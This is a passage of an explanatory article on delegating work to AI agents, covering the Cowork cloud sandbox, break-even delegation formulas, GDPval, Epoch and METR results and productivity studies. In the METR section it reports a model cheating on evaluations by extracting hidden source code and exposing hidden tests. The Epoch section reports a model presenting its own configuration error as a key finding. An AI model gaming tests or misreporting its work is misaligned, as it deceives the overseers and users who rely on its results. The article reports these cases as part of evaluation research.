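In July, Claude Cowork began running tasks in the cloud by default, but desktop users could still choose local processing (Bonggolto, 2026, *Claude Cowork lands on web and mobile*). On 6 October, Anthropic removed that choice for the Pro, Max and Ultra plans. Tasks already started on users' computers stayed there, and all new ones run in the cloud. Companies on Team and Enterprise plans can keep local sessions where they already use the desktop app.

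Each cloud session now gets its own sandbox, which Anthropic creates at the start and destroys at the end. It shares nothing with other sessions and can't reach the user's home or office network. All its internet traffic passes through a checkpoint outside the sandbox, which allows connections only to approved destinations and which the agent can't reconfigure. The credentials for connectors also stay outside. When Claude needs an email, Anthropic's servers make the request and pass on the result, so code running in the sandbox has no Gmail key to steal.

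If Claude needs a file from the user's computer, the desktop app checks her permissions and sends a copy of that one file. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on web, desktop, and mobile*, the folder must be connected, the app must be open, and the session must have begun on the desktop or be a scheduled task. So if the consultant started the receipts job from her phone, Claude couldn't reach the folder on her laptop. If she started it at her desk and closed the lid too soon, Claude would carry on with the files it had already fetched but couldn't open the rest.

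The new design also sends more data to Anthropic. Under the old design, a script could read all 31 PDFs inside the local virtual machine, and only the text it passed to the model had to leave the computer. Now the PDFs themselves go to Anthropic's servers, which may matter more than battery life to someone with confidential client files. Anthropic deletes the fetched copies when the user deletes the session.

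Running Cowork in the cloud also has smaller drawbacks. According to Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud*, very large files may be slower to handle, and working files that Claude doesn't deliver to the user disappear when the session ends.

Anthropic tells people to use Claude Code in the desktop app if they want new tasks to run on their own computers. That keeps their folders and history local, but Claude Code can run without a sandbox, as it did when Willison was looking for the cause of his scrollbar. A user who switches for privacy may therefore give the agent more power over the rest of her computer than the old Cowork had.

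### How the products compare

The table covers individual users as of late 2026. The Codex entries come from OpenAI's developer documentation, and the ChatGPT Work entries come mainly from its July announcement. MacStories' *Anthropic Introduces an In-App Browser for Claude Cowork* is the source for the cloud browser that ChatGPT Work gained in August. The Antigravity entries come from Google's announcements of November 2025 and May 2026.

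| Product | Where the work runs | Files and commands | Web, services and screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Cowork | A cloud sandbox for each session | Connected folders, through the desktop app; commands run in the sandbox | Connectors; a built-in browser or Chrome; computer use through the desktop app (beta) |
| Claude Code | The user's machine, in the terminal or desktop app | Project files and the command line | Whatever the command line can reach; computer use in the desktop app (beta) |
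| OpenAI Codex | The user's machine, or OpenAI's cloud with a copy of the project | Locally, reads almost anywhere and writes in the working folder by default | Local commands have no internet access by default; the cloud version has a separate setting; plugins, a built-in browser and computer use on the desktop |
| ChatGPT Work | OpenAI's cloud from the web or a phone; the desktop app can also use the local machine | Uploaded and connected files; local files on the desktop | Plugins; a cloud browser, and a built-in one on the desktop; computer use on the desktop |
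| Google Antigravity | The user's machine, through an app, code editor or command line | Project files and the terminal | A browser, in which the agent can test what it has built |

The office products start from connected services, and the products for programmers start from a project folder and a command line, but they now overlap a good deal.

### The same access does the work and the damage

Suppose the consultant widens her agent's access one step at a time. If the agent can reach only the folder, it produces the sheet, and she has to find any missing receipts and file the claim herself. The worst it can do to her files is ruin the ones in that folder, which she can restore if she has a backup.

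If she adds a read-only email connector, the agent can find the taxi firm's emailed receipt and confirm the £23.50 figure it had copied from her card statement. It can also read her correspondence with every other client. If the connector can send email as well, the agent can chase a supplier for a lost invoice without her help, but it could also write to the wrong supplier.

Finally, she lets it use the browser where she is signed in to the client's portal. The agent can then finish the whole job while she is at lunch. But if it misreads the £12 parking charge as £120 again and doesn't catch the mistake, it submits the wrong claim in her name. Before, the error would have stayed in a spreadsheet where she could notice it.

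Each step saves her an errand but also removes a point at which she would have seen the work. Some steps are more worth delegating than others. Having the agent read her email spares her a long search. Submitting the claim is the hardest step to undo, and delegating it saves only one click, so she could have the agent fill in the portal and stop before submitting. In Anthropic's July 2026 example of overnight work, Claude goes through email threads and call transcripts, prepares the briefing for a client meeting, and leaves the follow-up email unsent.

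## When is it worth handing a task to an agent?

The consultant's errands differ widely in how much time she saves by delegating them. In *Management as AI superpower*, a post in One Useful Thing from January 2026, Ethan Mollick gave a rule for deciding what to hand over, with three variables:

- *H*, the time the person would need to do the task herself
- *p*, the chance that one attempt by the agent gives her something she would accept
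- *c*, the time it takes her to instruct the agent, wait for it and check the result

### The break-even point

Suppose she tries the agent once and does the task herself if the result isn't good enough. She spends *c* whatever happens, and with probability 1 − *p* she spends *H* as well. Without the agent she would have spent *H*, so on average delegating saves her

*H* − [*c* + (1 − *p*)*H*] = *pH* − *c*

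Delegation therefore saves time on average when *p* is greater than *c*/*H*. If briefing and checking take a quarter as long as the task itself, the agent has to succeed more than one time in four.

Mollick's first example is a task that would take a person an hour. The agent does it in minutes, but the person needs half an hour to check the result, so delegating breaks even if the agent succeeds half the time (*p* = 0.5). An agent that succeeds nine times in ten saves 24 minutes on average, but when it fails, the person spends an hour and a half on a one-hour job. His second example is a ten-hour task, which he thinks could justify several hours of working with the AI. If "several" means three, the break-even success rate falls to 0.3, and an agent that succeeds six times in ten saves three hours on average.

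Long tasks are better candidates only if checking time grows more slowly than the time needed to do the work. The consultant might need 80 minutes to process her 40 receipts herself, but only five to write the request and 15 to compare the sheet with her card statement and look at the doubtful rows. The break-even value of *p* is therefore 25 per cent. Submitting the claim takes a minute, and checking that the agent did it correctly takes about as long, so no value of *p* makes it worth delegating.

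### Does it help to try again?

An agent will produce as many versions as the user asks for. If every attempt has the same chance of success, whatever happened before, she needs 1/*p* attempts on average and spends *c*/*p* in total. That is less than *H* when *p* is greater than *c*/*H*, which is the same threshold as before. If she gives up after *n* attempts and does the work herself, the average saving is

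[1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ] × (*H* − *c*/*p*)

The first bracket, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, is always positive. More attempts therefore make a gain or a loss larger, but they can't turn a loss into a gain.

Attempts are rarely independent, though. OpenAI tested its models on SRE-Bench, in which a model has to work out what a program does without seeing its source code. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9 per cent of the tasks in one attempt. If its attempts had been independent, it would have solved about 96 per cent within four, but it solved only 68.7 per cent. The three extra attempts solved roughly 29 per cent of the tasks it had failed at first, or about 11 per cent per attempt. Probably some tasks were within its ability and others mostly weren't, so a first failure suggested that the task was one of the harder ones.

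The consultant should therefore lower her estimate of *p* after a failure before deciding whether to try again. If *c* is a quarter of *H*, a 56 per cent chance of success justifies a first attempt, but an 11 per cent chance doesn't justify a second.

That applies to running the same request again, but usually she would tell the agent what was wrong. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study that uses the same formulas, points out that the chance of success then probably rises and the next check takes less time. A failed draft may also be worth repairing. In the break-even case, where the agent fails the one-hour task half the time, she would save an average of 20 minutes if each failure took only 20 minutes to fix.

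### The seven-hour task

Mollick's third case uses GDPval's results. The task takes an expert seven hours, checking the AI's version takes an hour, and the AI succeeds 72 per cent of the time. He concludes that delegating saves three hours on average. But the AI's successes save about five hours on average (0.72 × 7), so after an hour of checking the saving should be about four. His figure implies about two hours of overhead, including the checking. He mentions that prompts take time to write but doesn't say how long, and the study offers a better explanation for the extra hour.

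GDPval is a test built from ordinary professional work. Patwardhan and colleagues chose nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 per cent of US GDP, then 44 occupations within them done mostly on a computer. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task has a request, usually some reference files, and a finished product such as a spreadsheet or a slide deck. For a public set of 220 tasks, other experts in the same occupation judged whether the human's product or a model's was better, without being told which was which.

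On those 220 tasks, the experts took an average of 404 minutes to do the work, and graders took 109 minutes to assess it. At 72 per cent, the saving is 0.72 × 404 − 109, or 182 minutes. Mollick's estimate of three hours saved is therefore right if checking takes as long as it did in the study, but his "hour" of checking is too short.

Almost all of that overhead was human reading. GPT-5 took four to five minutes per task and cost less than a dollar, compared with $86 for the reviewer's time. The 109 minutes are only a rough estimate of *c*. The graders were comparing at least two products, which probably takes longer than checking one, but the figure excludes the time spent writing the request.

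The study's results also support the point about repeated attempts. The break-even success rate was about 27 per cent. GPT-4o succeeded on 12.5 per cent of tasks, so trying it once would have made the experts about 15 per cent slower, and retrying until it succeeded would have more than doubled their time. GPT-5 succeeded on 39 per cent, so one try would have made them 1.12 times as fast, and repeated tries 1.39 times. These figures are calculated from average times and scores, as nobody timed experts working with the models.

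#### Is a win rate the same as *p*?

A model scores on GDPval when graders prefer its work to an expert's, and later scores also count ties. A user may not need work that good. When Patwardhan and colleagues had more experts rate the comparisons GPT-5 had lost, the most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar", and only about 29 per cent of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". GPT-5 lost about 61 per cent of its comparisons, so roughly 18 per cent of its products were unfit for use, assuming that all the winning products were usable. For someone who only needs usable work, GPT-5's *p* was nearer 0.8 than 0.4.

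Other features of the test make it easier than real work. The requests include context that a professional would often have to find, and the tasks need no proprietary software, inside knowledge or conversations with colleagues. GPT-5 did worse in a variant with requests 42 per cent as long, so it is worth spending time on good instructions. On a 404-minute task, spending ten more minutes on the request saves at least that much time on average if it raises *p* by 2.5 percentage points.

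The models did best on tasks of under two hours and worse as tasks got longer, so using the averages overstates the saving. Suppose half of a person's tasks take two hours and succeed 84 per cent of the time, while the other half take 12 hours and succeed 60 per cent of the time. The averages are still seven hours and 72 per cent, but with two hours of overhead the saving is 2.4 hours per task instead of three. She would save more by delegating only the long tasks, because each short one loses her about 20 minutes on average.

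#### How high is *p* now?

The 72 per cent figure is out of date. When the study came out in the autumn of 2025, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6 per cent of its comparisons. In December, Fortune (2025) reported 70.9 per cent for GPT-5.2, the model behind Mollick's figure. In April, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reported 84.9 per cent for GPT-5.5, the company's newest win-or-tie score. With the same times as before, that would save 234 minutes, or nearly four hours.

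Since then, published scores have mostly compared models with one another. In July, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) gave only an Elo rating, a score based on head-to-head comparisons, from a version of the test run by the company Artificial Analysis. GPT-5.6 Sol was 254 points ahead of GPT-5.5, which on the usual Elo scale means its work would win about 81 per cent of comparisons between the two. Claude Opus 5.5 leads Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard*, which includes models released up to November, with 1,866 points. These ratings don't show how often a professional would accept the work, so they can't give a value for *p*, but they suggest that 84.9 per cent is now too low for this kind of task.

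It is far too high for some others. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced a benchmark for demanding work such as chip design, law and quantitative trading, and the best model scored 12 per cent on it in early November. If that score were the chance of success on a seven-hour task, delegating would save time only if instructing and checking took less than 50 minutes altogether. A user's own record with similar tasks is a better guide to *p* than either benchmark.

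### What if she accepts bad work?

So far the calculation has assumed that the person recognizes every failure. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a benchmark of tax work, opens with one that would be hard to recognize. Anna, who moved out of her condo in August 2024, asked an agent whether to complete its sale in October 2026 or January 2027. The agent correctly told her that either date would satisfy the residence requirement for a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains. It didn't mention that she would stop qualifying around the end of August 2027, which would matter if the sale were delayed. She could check every sentence of the answer, find no errors, and still not know about that deadline.

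Let *d* be the chance that the user catches a failure, and *L* the number of hours that a missed one eventually costs her. If she catches it, she does the task herself as before. If she misses it, she pays *L* instead of *H*. The average saving becomes

*pH* − *c* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)(*H* − *L*)

In the seven-hour example, *p* is 0.72 and *c* is two hours. If she catches 70 per cent of failures, 8.4 per cent of her delegated tasks end in a missed failure. If each missed failure wastes 40 hours, her average saving drops from three hours to about a quarter of an hour.

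The table shows the average saving in hours for other values, with *H*, *p* and *c* unchanged:

| Cost of a missed failure | Half of failures caught | 70% caught | 90% caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 2.6 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 40 hours | −1.6 | 0.3 | 2.1 |
| 100 hours | −10.0 | −4.8 | 0.4 |

If a mistake wastes ten hours, careful checking hardly matters. If it wastes 40, raising the share of failures she catches from 70 to 90 per cent saves about 1 hour 50 minutes per task, so she could nearly double the time she spends on instructions and checking and still save time overall. A person who skims the result to save time notices the drop in *c* at once but may not notice the drop in *d* for months.

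The inputs are invented, and *L* is the hardest to estimate. Patwardhan and colleagues left such costs out of their own calculation and listed this as a limitation. Their graders classed about 3 per cent of GPT-5's losses as "catastrophic", a category that includes errors such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. An average cost is a poor guide to a risk like that, because one such case can outweigh years of saved time.

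People make serious mistakes too, and the formula doesn't include them. If the consultant would make an unnoticed 40-hour mistake in one of every 20 such tasks she did herself, she would lose an average of two hours per task. Counting that loss adds a little over an hour and a half to the expected time saved by using the agent, since she still does the work herself in the one case in five where she catches a failure.

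Expertise affects several of these numbers at once. A software engineer who commented on One Useful Thing described running a business with Claude Code as the whole engineering team. The engineer has specialised in infrastructure for 20 years and spots errors there in seconds, but takes much longer to evaluate marketing copy. People are often worst at judging work on the tasks they do most slowly, which are the tasks the simple rule favours delegating because *H* is large.

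### Does waiting count?

A user can do other work while an agent runs. This made little difference in GDPval, where the model finished in minutes, but agents that operate a computer through its screen can take much longer. Suppose a one-hour task needs ten minutes of instructions, 40 minutes of agent time and ten minutes of checking. If the user watches the agent work, *c* equals *H* and delegation can't save her any time. If she spends that time on other work, *c* is 20 minutes and the break-even success rate falls to one in three.

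Some people do use the time this way. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, an analysis of Codex use, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found that more than 10 per cent of users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week.

Waiting can still be a problem if the agent needs an answer halfway through or the user has a deadline. OpenAI has reduced the first problem by letting GPT-6 Astra in Codex ask a question and continue with work that doesn't depend on the reply. The deadline is harder to get around. If the agent returns a bad result at four o'clock, the user starts her hour's work at four, even if she used the wait well.

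### Can the agent check its own work?

Another commenter on One Useful Thing called Mollick's advice "a bit stuck in 2025", arguing that the AI should do the first round of review because its effort is now abundant. GDPval provides some support for this. Patwardhan and colleagues gave GPT-5 a general instruction to check its work rigorously, including by converting each page or slide to an image and looking at it. GPT-5 then inspected its output this way in 97 per cent of runs, up from 15, and its win rate rose by five percentage points. On a 404-minute task, that gain is worth about 20 minutes of the user's time. Serious formatting errors still appeared in 64 per cent of PowerPoint files, down from 86.

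AI reviews can also compare well with human ones. EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026) describes an experiment in which former journal editors preferred the AI's feedback on research manuscripts to reports from paid experts. The 132 comparisons in the headline are weaker evidence, because another model, GPT-5.5, judged them. Giving an author useful comments is also easier than catching every serious error, which is what would raise *d*.

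The automated grader that OpenAI built for GDPval agreed with human experts 66 per cent of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71 per cent of the time. The grader, itself based on GPT-5, was less reliable on work by OpenAI's stronger models, which Patwardhan and colleagues connect with evidence that models favour their own output. It therefore makes sense to let the agent remove the obvious faults first, preferably with a different model as the reviewer, and to save the person's time for what depends on her own purpose. For Anna, that included what would happen if her sale fell through, which her agent could have missed even after checking all its arithmetic.

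### What is doing it oneself worth?

A person who does a task herself may learn something that makes later work faster. If this would save her *B* hours in future, she gives up that benefit whenever the agent succeeds. Ignoring missed failures, the average saving becomes *p*(*H* − *B*) − *c*, and break-even rises to *c*/(*H* − *B*). For the seven-hour task with two hours of overhead, setting *B* to three hours raises break-even from 29 to 50 per cent. At *p* = 0.72, the average saving falls from three hours to about 53 minutes.

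*B* is large the first time someone builds a financial model and close to zero the fortieth time they file their expenses. It is easy to leave out because delegating saves time immediately, while the missing skill only shows later. A university teacher commenting on Mollick's post worried that students who delegate their learning may never gain the expertise they need to manage agents.

Doing a task can also show people what they want from it, but delegating it can too. One reader objected that Mollick's model treats repeated rounds with an agent as mere inefficiency, because explaining an idea and evaluating the result had often led the reader to rethink it. The consultant might not realize that she wanted to bill a single client until she sees all 40 receipts in a sheet. The formula counts that sheet as a failed attempt that took 20 minutes of her time, even though she learned from it what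 to ask for.

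## How good is the finished work, and does output rise?

Most published scores compare a model with other models, or measure how often an expert prefers its work to a colleague's. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, tested models more as an employer would. It gave them tasks from its own staff's work and graded the results by the standard it applies to employees.

### Would an employer accept the work?

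In October 2026, Epoch reported how six models performed on 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Graders checked the work against a rubric listing what an employee's version would have to get right, and a model's score was the share of those items it met. Only a score of 100 per cent would mean that Epoch could safely hand over the task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 per cent.

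*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports hand-graded results for newer models. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65. Epoch's index of benchmark results would not have predicted this 17-point difference, because the two models roughly tie on it. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level Epoch would expect of a contractor on the data-centre analysis.

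An agent that meets 82 per cent of the requirements hasn't necessarily done 82 per cent of the work. Hong and colleagues warn that models may be meeting the easier ones. Suppose a task would take an employee ten hours. She first has to find out which requirements the agent missed. If they account for 18 per cent of the time, she then has just under two hours of work left. If they need judgement and account for half the time, she has five.

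Some of the faults are hard to find. One task was to run a pilot experiment on other models. GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22 per cent of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. The report's numbers matched the experiment's logs, so a reviewer would have had to ask why so many answers were missing to see the mistake.

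In the November research tasks, models also reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt, struggled to pick out the key findings and preferred their own output to better human work. Fable 5.1 also showed poor taste in October, when it produced a cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch's graphic style to work from. An Epoch designer made a clean, simple one.

The lack of passes is partly due to how Epoch chooses its tasks. It removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that models can do, the test will keep showing failures even as staff delegate more work. The tasks also all come from one research organisation, so the results are weak evidence of how well models handle other kinds of work, such as expense sheets.

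Results on other kinds of work vary widely. The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real freelance projects, including architecture, animation, audio and web apps, and people judge whether an agent's work is at least as good as a paid professional's. GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9 per cent of its comparisons on GDPval but met this standard on only 6.3 per cent of the freelance projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that figure, along with 8.3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8 per cent for Claude Fable 5. Scores are rising fast, as the best agent scored 2.5 per cent when the test launched.

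Even in programming, where tests can check the work, code that passes may not be good enough. In the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, agents fix reported problems in open-source projects, and automated tests decide whether they succeeded. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, asked whether the people who maintain those projects would accept the fixes. According to a March 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*, they would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that passed. METR adds that the agents didn't get the feedback a human colleague would normally give, and a maintainer's comments might have made some of the rejected fixes acceptable.

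### How long a task can an agent complete?

METR is best known for measuring *time horizons*. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task it would be expected to complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a time horizon is not how long the agent runs.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a method for testing agents on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR paid skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and timed them. It runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from how long the task takes a human. The 50 per cent horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the predicted chance of success is 50 per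 cent. METR reports an 80 per cent horizon in the same way.

In June 2026, METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different results. The model had cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. On another, its intermediate submissions included code that exposed information about the hidden tests.

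| Treatment of the cheating attempts | 50 per cent time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | About 11.3 hours (95% interval: 5 to 40 hours) |
| Leave them out | 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours) |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. The first treatment makes the most sense for someone who delegates work, because a program that passes her tests by looking up the answers is useless to her, though she would have to notice that it had looked them up.

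The test also has too few long tasks for models this capable. Since May 2026, METR has warned that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. When METR enlarged the collection to 228 tasks in January 2026, 31 of them were eight hours or longer, but only five of those times came from people doing the task, and the rest were estimates. Two months later, METR calculated that correcting errors in the human times might cut the leading models' 50 per cent horizons by about 30 per cent, though it couldn't rule out anything from no reduction to 60 per cent. A 30 per cent cut would bring a horizon of 11.3 hours down to about eight.

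Newer models have not made this easier. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

#### Why not delegate an 11-hour task and leave it?

At the 50 per cent horizon, the agent fails half the time. The length it can complete reliably is much shorter. If *h* is the 50 per cent horizon, METR's type of curve gives the chance of success on a task of length *t* as

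1 / [1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ]

where *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose the 80 per cent horizon is a fifth of the 50 per cent horizon, which makes *b* about 0.86. An agent with a horizon of 11.3 hours would then have these others:

| Chance of success | Length of task for a person |
|---|---|
| 50% | 11.3 hours |
| 80% | 2 hours 15 minutes |
| 90% | 53 minutes |
| 95% | 22 minutes |
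| 99% | 3 minutes |

The ratio of one to five is an assumption, and the bottom rows extrapolate the curve a long way. METR doesn't publish a 99 per cent horizon because that would need many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. Still, the table shows that it would be misleading to read "11 hours" as a day and a half of work that nobody needs to check.

An agent's chance of success also varies a lot between tasks of the same length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and sometimes succeeded on the rest. A user who learns which of her tasks fall into each group can therefore do much better than 50 per cent. Running a task again helps only if the agent sometimes succeeds on it.

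METR's tasks are also cleaner than most work, because they are self-contained and have clear success criteria. The person timed on them knew as little about the background as the agent did, and METR compares that person to a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who has worked on a project for years might finish an "11-hour" task in three hours, and so would save less time by delegating it. METR has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their results drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole rather than relying on an automated score.

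The measure can also mislead in the other direction. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Similarly, most of the consultant's 80 minutes of receipt work is reading 40 receipts one at a time, so the agent doesn't need a long time horizon for that part, only a low error rate.

The 50 per cent horizon is still useful. By the break-even rule, delegating an 11.3-hour task with an even chance of success saves time on average even if instructing and checking take five and a half hours. The figure supports delegating long tasks with a thorough check, provided that the checker can tell a success from a failure.

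### Do people get more done?

Good finished work doesn't necessarily mean that more gets done, so researchers have also tried to measure output directly. In an early trial from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Those tasks took 19 per cent longer than the others, though the tools used are now long out of date.

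METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first. It reported in February 2026 that tasks took the returning developers 18 per cent less time with AI than without it, and the new developers 4 per cent less. Neither result rules out a small slowdown, since both 95 per cent confidence intervals include tasks taking up to 9 per cent longer with AI.

METR doesn't trust those estimates, because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30 and 50 per cent of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting jobs that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. If a developer has ten 20-hour tasks, and AI cuts two of them to two hours and shortens the other eight by a tenth, it saves 26 per cent of the total time. But if the developer holds back those first two,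 the trial would measure a saving of only 10 per cent.

Cutting pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably put off more people. Developers who ran several agents at once also struggled to say how long a task had taken, because they worked on something else while they waited. METR thinks AI probably speeds developers up more than it did in early 2025, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much.

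METR's pilot *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026) avoids some of these problems because everyone worked with AI and nobody could hold back a task. It randomly assigned people to Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5 and gave them eight hours of active working time to make a program that trains an AI model run faster. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match the eight-hour result of those with Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8 times. But the pilot compares two models, so it doesn't show how much either helps compared with no AI. It also covers only one task, which may suit agents unusually well because measuring the program's running time gives constant feedback.

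#### The company that asked for twice as much

The best evidence from ordinary work comes from a software company whose chief technology officer told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The company measured output as merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests there between January 2024 and April 2026. The company almost reached its target in the tenth month.

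A simple comparison of developers who used AI with those who didn't would have been worthless. Before they adopted the tools, the early adopters were already producing far more than their colleagues, by nearly two standard deviations. The researchers therefore compared each developer with her own earlier record. Their basic model is

log(*y*) = *α* + *β*₁ × Adopted + *β*₂ × Post + *ε*

Here *y* is the number of pull requests a developer writes in a month, *α* is that developer's usual level, and *β*₁ is the effect of using AI. "Adopted" is 1 in months when the developer used AI, according to the tool logs, and 0 otherwise. "Post" is 1 in months after the target and 0 otherwise, and *ε* is the variation the other terms don't account for.

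People started using AI at different times, so colleagues whose use didn't change in a given month show what would probably have happened anyway. Suppose one developer goes from ten pull requests a month to 14 after she starts using AI, while those colleagues go from ten to 11. Her output rose 40 per cent and theirs rose 10 per cent, so the model's estimate of AI's effect is a rise of about 27 per cent (1.4 ÷ 1.1).

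He and colleagues found that output rose by about 12 per cent when a developer started using AI and kept rising with continued use. With strict controls for whatever else changed each month, it reached 1.5 times the earlier level. The company's overall figure nearly doubled, so part of that rise may have had other causes, or may have come from improvements that reached everyone at once, which the controls would have removed.

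The additional pull requests were larger, and more of them were features and bug fixes, so developers hadn't simply split their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. But nobody assigned the tools at random. If a developer began using AI heavily because she had just started a code-heavy project, the estimated gain from the tools would include some of the project's effect. The company also paid for unlimited use and encouraged experiments, so the researchers regard their result as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

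The share of pull requests that developers later reverted, or undid, stayed flat. That is reassuring about quality, but with twice as many pull requests, the number of reversals still doubled. The share also includes only faults that somebody found and thought worth undoing.

Anthropic's own figure for Claude Code is harder to interpret. The company has reported about 25 per cent more pull requests among people who use auto mode, in which a separate classifier, instead of the user, decides whether an action may go ahead. Fewer interruptions could well speed people up. But those who turn on auto mode probably already give agents a lot of work and have projects that suit them, much like the early adopters at the software company. A busy month could also lead someone to both turn on auto mode and submit more code. To separate these explanations, Anthropic would have to offer auto mode to a random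 half of its users and compare everyone in the two halves, whether or not they turned it on.

### Why doesn't more code mean more products?

Pull requests are a step towards a product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, and that downloads did not rise to match.

Simple arithmetic can produce a gap of that size. Suppose coding makes up a share *s* of the work behind a release and AI makes it *k* times as fast, while everything else takes as long as before. The number of releases then rises by a factor of

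1 / (1 − *s* + *s*/*k*)

An increase of 180 per cent corresponds to a *k* of 2.8. If coding is 36 per cent of the work, the formula gives 1.3, or 30 per cent more releases. Even if coding took no time, releases would rise by only 56 per cent. The 36 per cent is chosen to fit the result, but it's a believable share for teams that also have to decide what to build, agree on a design, review each other's work and support customers. The calculation also treats the increase in activity as an increase in speed, although the two aren't the same.

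**Review** became the bottleneck at the company with the doubling target. By the end, each reviewer was handling about twice as many pull requests. A reviewer with ten hours a week can spend half an hour on each of 20 pull requests. If 40 arrive, she can leave half waiting, which delays the product, or spend 15 minutes on each. The company moved much of the work to automated reviewers, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The count of merged pull requests doesn't reflect this change in review.

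*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a similar pattern in open-source AI repositories from 224 organisations. Where a pull request showed no trace of AI, someone other than its author reviewed it about 80 per cent of the time. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests with such traces. This gap disappears when the analysis weights the figures by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors account for it. For contributors classed as "fleet operators", the review rate fell below 30 per cent. But that group's rate was only about 50 per cent in early 2024, before agentic tools were in use, so part of the difference comes from who these people are.

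New code must also fit in with what is already there. In He and colleagues' study of one company, the gains were concentrated in newer repositories and barely present in old ones. An old system often has unwritten rules and other programs that depend on its quirks, so a change that takes an agent ten minutes to write may take a team days to make safe. Several agents working at once can also produce changes that work separately but break when combined.

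**Demand** also limits output. A company's customers may not want twice as many features, and people don't have twice as much time to try new apps. The consultant still has only 40 receipts a quarter. If an agent handles them four times as fast, she gets an hour back but produces no more expense sheets. Whether her business produces more depends on how she uses that hour, and she may reasonably take it off.

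Finally, some of the extra activity is work that nobody would have done by hand. Some developers in METR's second trial said that with agents they attempted different types of tasks that suited AI's strengths. Such work can be useful, but it's worth less than the time it would have taken without an agent, or they would have done it before. Suppose the consultant wants a chart of her travel costs by client, which would take her three hours to make by hand and is worth half an hour of her time. If an agent reduces the effort to 20 minutes, she gains ten minutes. Measuring the gain against the three hours would overstate it as two hours and 40 minutes.

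The difference is probably large at the AI companies. Anthropic has reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. In July 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR used that figure and standard economic assumptions to estimate that the productivity of individual researchers there had more than doubled.

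## Which decisions stay with the person?

When an agent writes the code, a person still has to decide what to build and whether the result is good enough. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that people using Claude Code make most of the decisions about what to do, while the agent makes most of those about how to do it. The study covers about 400,000 sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026.

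### Who decides what in Claude Code?

The model Claude Sonnet 4.6 analysed the transcripts, which no researcher read. It listed the meaningful decisions in each session and classed them as planning (what to do, which approach to take and what counts as finished) or execution (which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run). It then attributed each decision to the user or to Claude. On average, people made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions and 20 per cent of the execution decisions.

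In the receipts job, billing a single client is a planning decision, and reading the PDFs with a script is an execution decision. The 70 per cent figure counts every planning decision equally, though. A user who makes seven small ones while Claude makes the three that determine a program's design also scores 70 per cent.

When Claude proposes an approach and the user accepts it, it is also hard to say who decided. The economists Aghion and Tirole distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which goes to whoever controls the information. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies this distinction to AI, arguing that a system that selects the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even if a manager still approves the decision. Someone who picks the first of three database designs that Claude suggests has formally made a planning decision, but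 may have contributed little to it.

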